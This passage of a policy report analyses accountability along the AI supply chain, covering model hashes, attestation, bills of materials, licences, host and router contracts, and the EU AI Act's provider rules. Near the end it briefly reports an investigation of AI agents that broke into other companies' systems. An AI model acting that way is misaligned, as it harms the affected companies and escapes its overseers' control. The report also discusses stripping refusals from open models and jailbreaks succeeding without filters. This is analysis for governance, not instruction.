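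Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall argue that an evaluator who records the hash can later verify that the served copy is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. This slightly overstates what the hash proves, because Replicate reports the hash itself, and a dishonest host could report the right hash while running something else. The hash is still very useful if the host is honest.

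A hash also can't show how much a model has changed. An 8-bit copy has a completely different hash from the 16-bit original even if it behaves almost identically. A host that compresses a model would therefore need to publish a new hash, describe how it made the copy, and run the safety tests again.

### When should a provider announce a change?

Eight of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish release notes, but these mostly cover new models and prices. The researchers propose different duties for different kinds of change.

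| Change | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|
| A large shift in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| A measurable drift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| A new system prompt, filter, routing rule, tool or computing budget | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

The last row matters most for hosted models because it covers changes outside the weights. For example, Azure's fix to gpt-oss's reasoning setting would probably have required a notice, which could have alerted deployers to repeat their own tests.

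The first row needs careful thresholds, because a test with too few requests would miss most modest rises in harmful compliance. A provider could also tune its service to the fixed set of prompts while its behavior on other prompts changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret ones.

They expect providers to resist because the rules would raise costs, expose them to audits and make quick changes harder. They also leave open-weight models for future work, since deployers can alter a model after its release. Such alterations seem less of an obstacle than they suggest, because a host knows when it changes its filter and a deployer knows when it changes its prompt, so each could report its changes.

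### A parts list for AI products

A *bill of materials* lists the parts of a product. One for Composer 2 would list Kimi K2.5 as the base model, Moonshot as its developer, Anysphere as the company that trained it further, and Fireworks as a host. With such a list, Fynn wouldn't have needed a debug proxy.

The House committees want an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers can identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. The report's twelve recommendations also include a standard for where models come from and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and the most sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

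An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 describes such a list, which would cover the software, data and hardware behind an AI system. The Defense Department could demand it within 48 hours. The list would have to be machine-readable and detailed enough for the department to judge the effect of a newly discovered weakness. If someone found a hidden flaw in one version of Qwen, for example, officials could search thousands of lists for that version instead of contacting every contractor.

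The value of the list depends on how far back it goes. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports that research by the networking company Cisco found country-of-origin labels can hide a model's earlier sources and the behavior it inherited from them. The American company Bespoke Labs used DeepSeek R1 to train the model that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan, so a "made in America" label would have been defensible but unhelpful. The list would need to include the base model and any models that supplied training data.

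Each company in the chain also has to be honest with the next. If a start-up hides its base model from a bank, the bank will unknowingly pass on an incomplete list.

### How attestation works

Users have to trust the provider to report the name, hash and parts list honestly. Attestation replaces some of this trust with a statement signed by the hardware.

It begins with a measurement. As the host's machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the results:

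*m_k* = *H*(*m_(k−1)* ‖ *H*(*c_k*))

where *c_k* is the *k*-th component, *m_(k−1)* is the measurement so far, ‖ means that the two values are joined together, and *m_0* is a string of zeros. The final value depends on every component and on their order. If the host changes the program that serves the model and nothing else, the final value changes too. To cover the model itself, the software also has to hash the weight files as it loads them and add the result.

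The customer's app then sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs the final measurement and the random number together, using a secret key its manufacturer put inside it. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old signed statement from when it was still running the right model.

To check the statement, the app confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the measurement with the expected value for the tested version, which it can get from an auditor or calculate if the host has published its software. If all three checks pass, the app encrypts the customer's request with a key that only the measured software can use, so the host can't secretly send it to another machine.

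The graphics chips that run the model need the same protection, or the host could attest the main processor and alter the model on the graphics chips. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from chips of this kind, and a host has physical access to its own machines.

Even when attestation works perfectly, it covers only what the measured machine runs.

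| Part of the served system | Does the host's attestation cover it? |
|---|---|
| Weights, number format and chat template | Yes, if the software measures the files |
| System prompt stored inside the measured software | Yes |
| System prompt fetched from another server | No, unless the software measures it on arrival |
| Filter on another server | No, unless that server has its own attestation |
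| Instructions that the deployer's app adds | No |
| Router's choice of a different host | No, but the app can reject a host whose measurement doesn't match |

Suppose a host serves DeepSeek R1 from an attested machine and runs the filter on a separate server. If the host turns the filter off, the machine's measurement stays the same and every signature is still valid, but most jailbreaks would now get an unsafe answer.

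A system prompt can go unmeasured in the same way. If the measured program downloads the prompt every morning, the host can change it daily without changing the program. The host could fix this by having the program send a signed hash of the prompt with each answer. The customer could then tell when the prompt had changed without being able to read it.

Attestation also doesn't help if nobody has tested the system, because it can prove that a service runs exactly the software it ran last week, but not that the software is free of faults. For a product like Composer 2, whose weights outsiders can't download, attestation could prove that the model hadn't changed since an audit, but the auditor would still need Anysphere's word or its training records to learn what the model came from.

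### Should companies have to disclose Chinese models?

The US government is considering a much simpler measure that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from 18 November 2026, cites three people who said the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. It was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule.

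The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without restricting them, which the report calls a "name and shame" campaign. Airbnb responded that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses its few Chinese ones only through approved American service providers. China's embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

There is a reasonable case for telling people about Chinese models in particular. Some of them repeat Beijing's talking points, and a traveller who asks an assistant about Taiwan might want to know that. Their developers also publish few safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only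 31 specific models, and only nine had a result by launch.

But SemiAnalysis gave every release equal weight, so a little-used model counts as much as R1. It also examined only Chinese companies, and its figure would be more informative alongside the same count for American and European ones. In Abraham and Bucknall's audit, the two companies that got no credit for numerical safety results were DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral is French, so a rule about Chinese models wouldn't cover it.

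The rule would also require disclosure from some safer services but not from some riskier ones. Microsoft would have to make a disclosure for a product built on MAI-DS-R1, which gave fewer harmful answers than the original R1 in Microsoft's tests, while a company that removed the refusals from an American model would not. Requiring every company to name its base model and host, whatever their nationality, would avoid this problem and still let customers avoid Chinese models.

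Cost is a weak objection to naming models. DoorDash gave investigators an account of its 25 model families, so it could presumably publish one on its website. Small companies may find naming models harder, because they often buy software from suppliers who don't tell them which models it contains. Cost is a stronger objection to attestation, which needs suitable chips and software that outsiders can check.

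### What would disclosure reveal about safety?

If Airbnb disclosed on its website only that its assistant uses Qwen, guests would learn very little about how the assistant behaves. Alibaba has released many Qwen models, Airbnb has customised the ones it uses, and any system prompt or filter would also change the answers.

An exact version would help researchers more than it would help guests. Researchers could download the weights, measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, and compare the results with the live service's. If the results differed, they would know that something in the service had changed the model's behavior, though they might not know what. Composer 2's customers couldn't have asked anyone to do this before Fynn's discovery.

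Users would learn most from a test of the finished service. A company could publish the results along with the date, the model's version and hash, the number format, the host, and whether it had retrained the model or added a filter. It would repeat the test whenever one of these changed. At the prices used earlier, running the 2,200-request test once on one service would cost about $5 in output tokens, plus the cost of judging the answers.

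Some details should stay private. Publishing a filter's full keyword list would help people get around the filter, and a system prompt may contain business secrets. The company could show both to an auditor and publish only their hashes. Outsiders could then tell when either had changed and ask whether the company had repeated the test.

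## How do developers and hosts pass responsibility to their customers?

Developers publish weights without a warranty, hosts and routers promise little about what the model writes, and the deployer usually accepts the remaining risk by agreeing to the terms of service. Even a user who identifies the model, host and filter that produced a dangerous answer may find that none of the companies involved had promised anything about it.

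### What the licences require

DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model and disclaims all warranties and liability. The licence has no rules about use, so a host can ignore DeepSeek's advice to build a risk control system. Its one condition is that anyone who passes on a copy must include the copyright notice and the licence text. This hardly affects hosts, because a host that sells answers doesn't give its customers a copy of the weights.

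Meta wrote its own licence for its Llama models. A company that runs Llama agrees to a use policy that forbids, among other things, promoting violence and practising medicine without a licence. The company must also tell users about known dangers of its system. If someone sues Meta over the company's use of the model, the company must indemnify Meta (cover the cost). Meta can end the licence if it discovers that the company has broken the terms.

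OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, with a very short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. OpenAI warns in the model card that companies may need to add their own safeguards to match those in its service, and that it can't revoke access once the weights are public. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other companies would build the systems around the model and make their own safety decisions.

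| | DeepSeek R1 | Llama | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | None listed | A long list | Anything illegal |
| Removing the model's refusals | Allowed | Forbidden since Llama 3.2 | Allowed if lawful |
| Labelling | Keep the licence text with copies | Display "Built with Llama" | Mark changed files when distributing them |
| Warranty from the developer | None | None | None |
| Duty to cover claims against the developer | None | Yes | Only for claims that result from a warranty the company itself offers |

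The last entry for gpt-oss comes from a clause in the Apache licence that lets a company sell a warranty on the software, but only on its own behalf. A host could therefore promise that its copy of gpt-oss refuses certain requests, but it would have to keep that promise without any help from OpenAI.

Companies that retrain a model can add their own warnings. Microsoft says MAI-DS-R1 is not intended for medical advice, safety-critical systems or decisions affecting personal well-being. It recommends filters, continuous monitoring and, for sensitive uses, human review. Perplexity's model card for R1 1776 contains no such limits or recommendations. Deployers can learn much more about the risks from Microsoft's card, but neither company promises in its card that its model is safe.

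### Who sells the model on a large cloud?

Different models have different sellers on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models itself, according to its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. It classifies them as "Third-Party Content" and has customers accept the licences that Alibaba published with the weights. Anthropic sells its closed Claude models on Bedrock directly, under its own terms.

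Anthropic has a contract with each Claude customer. The contract requires the customer to follow Anthropic's usage policy, answer reasonable questions about its identity and use, and warn its own users to check factual claims. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the policy, but Alibaba cannot do this to someone who buys Qwen from AWS.

AWS's general customer agreement covers what the Qwen licences leave out. It has long disclaimed warranties for third-party content, limited AWS's liability to a year's fees, and allowed AWS to suspend customers whose use creates a security risk or could make AWS liable. Amazon also runs automated checks for abuse on Bedrock.

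### What a host and a router promise

Together AI, a specialist host, updated its terms in May 2026. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) apply to ordinary customers, and its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) applies to companies that commit to a minimum yearly spend. The table includes Anthropic's terms on Bedrock for comparison.

| | Together AI | OpenRouter, ordinary | OpenRouter, enterprise | Claude on Bedrock |
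|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Unlawful, obscene or libellous material, or material harmful to minors | Illegal use, breaking the model's terms, unapproved attacks on models | Illegal use, breaking the model's terms | Anything against Anthropic's usage policy |
| Monitoring | May monitor use | May screen requests | Can act on violations that it detects | Can ask about identity and use |
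| Warranty | Service works materially as documented | None | Service works as documented | None for answers |
| Seller covers claims against the customer | Intellectual property, up to $1 million | None | Intellectual property, but not over the model's answers | Intellectual property, including over answers |
| Customer covers claims against the seller | None | Anything connected with the customer's use | Claims over content, or over the customer's reliance on answers | Claims over its inputs or forbidden uses |
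| Suspension | Breach, legal duty or credible risk of harm | Any reason or none | Breach of the agreement or the model's terms | Includes suspected misuse and security risks |

None of these sellers promises that the model will refuse a dangerous request or give safe advice. They protect customers only against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that an answer copied someone's book. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer customers of its own paid service similar protection for the model's answers. This protection does not cover a deployer whose customer is poisoned after following the model's advice.

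OpenRouter makes its customers "solely responsible" for choosing a model and judging whether it suits their use, including public-facing uses. Those customers must also get their own customers to agree to each model's terms, so a shop would in theory need its shoppers to accept the terms of the model behind its chat window. OpenRouter links to those terms but warns that some links may be missing or wrong.

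The phrase "Model Provider" could also mislead customers. OpenRouter's terms state that each provider "retains sole control over access to its Model". That is true of Anthropic and Claude. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, each host controls access to its own copy, but DeepSeek has no control over the copies that other companies run. A customer who reads "provider" as "developer" could wrongly assume that DeepSeek supervises those companies' services.

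Customers also can't freely test what they are responsible for judging. OpenRouter forbids jailbreaking and other adversarial tests without written approval, which it gives case by case, often within five business days. Together AI's ban on benchmarking could also deter a careful customer from testing. Both companies have reasons for these rules, since a test can look just like an attack, but customers who have to vouch for a model's safety should be allowed to run adversarial tests on it.

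### One dangerous answer, contract by contract

Suppose the hardware shop's assistant tells a shopper that two drain cleaners, one containing bleach and the other acid, are safe to use together, and the shopper inhales chlorine gas. The shop reached the model through OpenRouter on ordinary terms. The host had retrained DeepSeek R1 to sound friendlier and more helpful, which accidentally made it less cautious about chemicals. Suppose also that the host uses the same terms as Together AI.

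| From | To | Promise that bears on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Host | None, only permission to use and change R1 |
| Host | Router | Unknown, because their contract is private |
| Host | Shop | Perhaps that the service works as documented |
| Router | Shop | None |
| Shop | Shopper | Whatever the shop's own terms and product pages say |
| DeepSeek, host or router | Shopper | None |

DeepSeek gave its weights away with a warranty disclaimer, and the host then changed them. Even without the disclaimer, DeepSeek could argue that its own version would have warned the shopper. Someone could check this by asking both versions the same question many times, provided the host had kept the weights it was serving that day.

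It is unclear whether the shop could claim under the host's warranty. OpenRouter makes the shop accept the terms for each model, which may include the host's. But accepting the host's terms doesn't necessarily entitle the shop to its warranty, and the host could argue that its only customer is OpenRouter.

If the warranty did apply, the outcome would depend on the host's documentation. A host that promised only a working connection to a chat model would not breach the warranty if the model gave bad advice. If the host described the model as the original R1 and did not disclose the retraining, the shop would have a much stronger argument. Even then, the only remedy under Together AI's terms is reasonable effort to correct the fault, which would not cover an injured person's medical costs.

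The shop itself may also have broken the host's rules. Together AI forbids customers from sending it "medical information of any nature". If the shopper had mentioned asthma when asking about fumes, the shop's app would have passed that on to the host. The shopper would have had a sensible reason to mention it, since it could have helped the assistant give better advice.

The router's terms are the least favourable to the shop. OpenRouter provides its service "as is" and doesn't promise that answers suit safety-critical or customer-facing uses. It leaves human review and safeguards to the customer. If the shop still had a valid claim, the most it could recover would be

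max(*F*, $100)

where *F* is what the shop paid OpenRouter in the previous twelve months. A shop that had spent $900 and owed the shopper $50,000 could recover at most 1.8% of the loss. It might get nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses. If the shopper sued OpenRouter as well, OpenRouter could ask the shop to pay its legal costs.

An enterprise contract would improve the shop's position only a little. OpenRouter promises enterprise customers that the service will work as documented, but a router that passes along a terrible answer unchanged has still worked as documented. OpenRouter accepts responsibility for its subcontractors but states that model providers are not subcontractors. It also caps what it pays for indemnities and confidentiality breaches at $500,000, while the customer's duty to indemnify OpenRouter has no such cap.

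The shopper has dealt only with the shop and signed none of the contracts between the companies. Those contracts give the shopper no rights, but their liability caps don't by themselves limit what the shopper could claim under the law, which the next section covers. Among the companies, the shop has accepted nearly all the risk of the model's answer, though it neither wrote the answer nor changed the model.

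### What OpenRouter enforced in November 2026

A router can still impose standards on hosts, whatever it promises its customers. OpenRouter did so in November 2026 after outsiders tested how hosts handled private data. The tests did not cover whether models gave harmful answers.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos ran the tests by putting canary tokens in about two million prompts. A canary token is bait that alerts its owner when someone uses it. The bait included unique web links and login keys for empty Amazon accounts. Nobody else had a copy, so anyone who tried a key must have got it from the prompt.

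Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos ran the test from July to November and found attackers stealing data from three hosts. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the hosts knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. In the worst case, attackers took every request Dragos sent in several short periods in late October, and tried some of the stolen keys within hours. Other prompts leaked without a break-in, some through sellers on marketplaces for AI access. These leaks often came from services where Dragos had asked for zero data retention.

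On 22 November OpenRouter removed three hosts and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. The company notified all customers who might be affected and will require proof before restoring the label, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It is also adapting Dragos' method for regular tests and checking whether hosts forward requests to other companies.

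OpenRouter removed three hosts but hadn't named them by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). It links to public notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI, but doesn't identify them as the hosts it removed. A deployer who buys directly from a host therefore can't tell whether OpenRouter recently removed that host. Publishing the names would have helped those customers, though OpenRouter may have had legal reasons not to.

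A host removed from OpenRouter loses all the traffic that OpenRouter would have sent it, and a host without the zero-retention label loses customers who insist on zero retention. OpenRouter could penalize a host in the same ways if its copy of a model gives harmful answers, for example by creating a "tested safeguards" label and withdrawing it after a bad result.

Evidence about safety would be harder to gather than evidence of a leaked prompt. A single use of a stolen canary key is enough to show that a prompt leaked, but a safety test produces a rate, so detecting a small difference between hosts takes many requests. OpenRouter would also have to decide what counts as harmful, and some of its customers want models that refuse less. But it already tests its hosts' skills, so it has the means to test their safety too.

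### What NIST and the Partnership on AI recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* that a company deploying another organisation's pre-trained model may not recognise risks specific to its own use. NIST considers everyone involved to share responsibility for making the system fit for its purpose. It also recommends that companies monitor the pre-trained models they use and plan for failures in systems they get from others.

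The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published guidance on open models in 2024. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* distinguishes between companies that provide a model, those that adapt it, those that host it and those that build applications on it. It recommends measures such as instructions for later users, monitoring for misuse and channels for reporting incidents.

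This division fits the drain-cleaner case better than the contracts do. The host adapted and hosted the model, so it would have to test its retrained version and watch for problems after launch. The shop would be responsible for checking advice about the products it sells. Under OpenRouter's terms, the shop is responsible for almost all of this.

Both sets of guidance are voluntary, and companies can easily use "shared responsibility" as an excuse. If four companies each assume that another has tested the assistant on household chemicals, all four can claim to support the principle while nobody runs the test. The guidance would be more useful if companies wrote it into contracts that specified who runs each test and when.

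### Who should bear the responsibility?

Anthropic's criticism of Z.ai rests on the view that a developer should release a capable model only with meaningful safeguards. The developer chose the training data and usually knows the model's weaknesses first. DeepSeek, for example, had measured how often jailbreaks got unsafe answers from R1 without its filter, and few hosts could easily have repeated that work. A developer can also fix a fault once for everyone who adopts the next version.

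But the developer loses control of its safeguards once other companies run the model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. If developers had been made to pay for every misuse, they might have stopped publishing weights, leaving Hugging Face with no model to run during its break-in. It seems fair to hold a developer responsible for the model it released and what it disclosed about that model, but not for a stranger's later retraining.

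A *host* sees requests as they arrive and can cut off a customer immediately. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that companies selling computing power could keep records, verify customers and enforce rules. The paper is mainly about training very large models, but a host that sells answers has at least as much control over its service.

Close monitoring conflicts with privacy, and the records a host keeps to catch abuse also give thieves more to steal. When requests come through a router, the host may not know which business sent them. It also can't tell whether a question about two chemicals comes from a shopper who has both at hand or a student doing homework. These limits are a good reason not to blame the host for every bad answer, but it is still responsible for testing its own changes.

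Most of the contracts put responsibility on the deployer, who knows what the product is for and who will use it. The programmer Senko Rašić accepts much of this, arguing in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* (2026) that customers of a router have to vouch for particular hosts and pin them. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, such as the tools that let it run code. The deployer often builds that software or chooses which files it can read.

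Rašić's advice is sensible but hard for a small business to follow. Dragos needed months and two million prompts to find the leaks, which the breached hosts hadn't noticed. A hardware shop can't test on that scale. It is reasonable to expect the shop to ask the assistant about its fifty most dangerous products before launch, but the shop can't find out that the host has since retrained the model unless the host tells it or it keeps repeating the test.

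This leads to the argument that whoever changed the model should be responsible. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* calls for a new safety evaluation after further tuning, and the company that did the tuning is the obvious one to run it. In the drain-cleaner case, the host chose to retrain R1 and could have compared the new version with the original before selling it.

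Such a rule works badly when nobody changed the weights. A host that runs an unmodified R1 without a filter offers a service that is far easier to abuse than DeepSeek's. Harm can also come from several changes together, such as a slightly weaker model combined with a system prompt that discourages warnings. Punishing every alteration would also discourage work like Microsoft's, whose version of R1 was safer in the company's own tests.

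The rule would work better if it covered decisions about the whole served system, including leaving out a safeguard that the developer recommended. A host could accept that duty in its contracts now. It would tell customers when it retrains or compresses a model or changes a filter, publish its safety results for the new version, and pay for losses if it had hidden the change. The shop would still be responsible for its own system prompt, but it would know when to test the model's answers about drain cleaners again.

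## Whom does the law hold responsible?

Any compensation for the shopper who inhaled chlorine gas would depend on the law where the injury happened. The EU's AI Act assigns its duties for models to developers and mostly does not address hosts. The EU's new product liability rules are more likely to apply to a host, at least one that has retrained the model. China regulates the company that offers the service to the public. In the United States, state AI safety laws cover only developers of the very largest models, and no court appears to have decided what a host owes to someone harmed by a model it serves.

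### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. R1 is a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can do many kinds of tasks. The hardware shop's assistant is an *AI system*, a product with a model inside it.

A model's *provider* is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is still its provider. R1's provider is therefore DeepSeek, not Hugging Face.

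The Act defines a *deployer* as anyone "using an AI system under its authority" for more than private purposes, according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. The hardware shop is a deployer. If it offers the assistant under its own name, it is probably also the provider of that system. A *downstream modifier* is a company that changes another company's model, and it may become the provider of the new version.

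| Company | Likely role | Main duties for the model or assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Provider of R1 | A copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| Host running R1 unchanged | None that clearly fits | None |
| Host that retrains R1 | Modifier, usually too small a one to become a provider | None |
| Router | None that clearly fits | None |
| Hardware shop | Deployer, and probably provider of the assistant | Make sure shoppers know they are talking to an AI |

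Hosts fit none of these roles because "placing on the market" means supplying a model in the EU for the first time. A host that starts selling R1 months after DeepSeek released it is supplying a model that is already on the market. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes AI *systems* available, but it has no matching category for models. A host that also runs its own chat app on R1 would be the provider of that app.

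In one case, a downstream company takes over the developer's role without changing the model. If the developer has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system there becomes the model's provider.

### What the open-source exemption leaves

Providers of general-purpose models have four basic duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the data summary, but neither duty covers a model's safety behavior, such as whether R1 explains how to make a nerve agent.

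To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute them. R1's MIT licence clearly grants these rights. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and the European Commission lists limits based on the number of users among the terms that disqualify a licence. A licence may include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A developer may also sell access to the model, as DeepSeek does, as long as the free download remains available.

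The exemption is narrower for models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever the licence. A developer can't avoid the category by pointing to its model's safeguards, which is sensible for open weights because anyone can remove those safeguards. Training R1 took about a third of 10²⁵ operations, so DeepSeek has none of these duties for it unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk.

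The duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them starting a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, lists the Commission's new powers, which include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. DeepSeek released R1 before the duties began, so it has until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments to the Act didn't postpone any of this, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

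So far the Commission's AI Office has concentrated on developers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* a reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other companies' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases.

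The hardware shop would probably deal with a national authority rather than the AI Office. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, the AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the model, such as DeepSeek's own app. National authorities supervise most products that other companies build on R1. Many countries were slow to prepare for this role. The Yicai reporter 高 (2026) noted in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

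The same article describes how companies building on a model can complain about its provider, for example over poor documentation. Such a complaint would achieve little for R1, because the exemption means DeepSeek doesn't owe them the documentation.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify how much a company must change a model before it becomes the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the company's training takes more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original.

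The guidelines estimate training operations for ordinary language models as

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The formula assumes that every weight works on every token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token, so the smaller number gives a better estimate of the work done.

Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 is a good test case. Its training set had 460,000 examples. Assuming each is 2,000 tokens long, one pass through the set covers 920 million tokens.

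| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| R1's original training | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold for a modifier | One third of the original | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Retraining once on Microsoft's examples | 6 × 37 billion × 920 million | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |

The retraining is about 5,400 times below the threshold, and ten passes through the data would still leave it more than 500 times below. The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the test is effectively whether the modifier trained on a third as many tokens as the developer. For R1, a third is 4.9 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 billion examples of this length.

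Yet this retraining greatly changed how the model answered political questions. A company could use the same amount of training to make the model censor more or stop refusing dangerous requests, and the rule would treat all three versions alike.

Removing refusals also takes little computing. Anthropic estimated that it cost $4,400 to do this to GLM-5.3. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would rent one chip for 2,200 hours. The guidelines estimate operations from hardware as

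*C* = *N* · *L* · *H* · *U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time in seconds, *H* is the chip's peak speed and *U* is the share of that speed in use. With an Nvidia H100 at 989 trillion operations a second and half of its peak speed in use, the result is about 4 × 10²¹.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Removing the refusals would take about 1/850 of the first threshold and an eighth of the second. A host could therefore remove nearly all of a model's refusals and stay well below both thresholds.

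Anysphere, by contrast, built its coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and one of its executives said that three-quarters of the computing went into Anysphere's own training. If so, Anysphere used three times as much computing as Moonshot had, or nine times the threshold, and would be the provider of a new model in the EU. The rule therefore covers a company that uses a lot of computing to make a model better at programming, but does not cover one that uses little to make a model willing to help with an attack.

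The European Commission chose computing power because a company can calculate it before starting work, and a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that, to support innovation, modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Without such a limit, a dentist's software supplier that trained R1 on a few thousand appointment messages might have to produce the same paperwork as a model developer. The Commission adds that more modifiers may become providers as companies use more computing power for retraining, and that its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.

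There may be room to argue that the rule doesn't settle the matter for refusal removal. The threshold is only "indicative", the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If GLM-5.3 counted as a model with systemic risk, the Commission could argue that an altered copy that attempts nearly every harmful request meets that test, though it would be arguing against its own published threshold.

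Most companies that modify a model wouldn't have to restore its refusals even if they counted as providers. Their duties would cover only the modification, so they would mainly have to document the new training and data. The full safety duties apply only if the original model had systemic risk.

When a host's modification falls below the threshold for creating a new model, it is unclear whether anyone has to keep the record accurate. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines assign responsibility for such modifications. DeepSeek can't describe a change it has never seen, and the host that made the change has no clear duty to describe it.

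### High-risk uses and Article 25

The Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants or act as safety parts in certain regulated products. For these, Article 25 moves responsibility to whoever makes the important change, regardless of computing power. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

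If a recruitment agency takes a general chat service built on R1 and sells it as a tool for rejecting applicants, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chat service's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system but must help the agency, for example by disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that its system is not for high-risk uses.

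Article 25 also contains the clearest duty for hosts. The maker of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on the information and technical help the maker needs. A host that serves R1 to the recruitment agency would have to sign such an agreement, and would almost certainly have to disclose its number format and filters. The exception for free open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the article seems to require an agreement with DeepSeek as well. It is hard to see how that would work, since DeepSeek only posted a file for download and may never have heard of the agency.

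The 2026 amendments made breaches of these duties punishable by fines but postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for safety parts in regulated products. The Commission is still preparing guidance on these responsibilities and on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A shop's AI assistant that gives bad advice about drain cleaners would probably not be high-risk even once those rules apply.

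A ban that began on 2 December 2026 comes closer to regulating refusals directly. It covers systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material. A provider breaks the law if such output is foreseeable and repeatable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union gives refusal training and filters as examples of safeguards. It also expects providers to correct misuse that comes to light, and it considers whether they released the system openly.

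The ban mainly concerns models that make images, video or sound. It makes the developer responsible only for misuse that doesn't need "significant technical modification". If a host strips the safeguards from an open image model and offers the result as a service, the developer has a good defence and the host is the obvious party to hold responsible. The Act has no equivalent rule about weapons or cybercrime for text models.

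### Product liability in the EU

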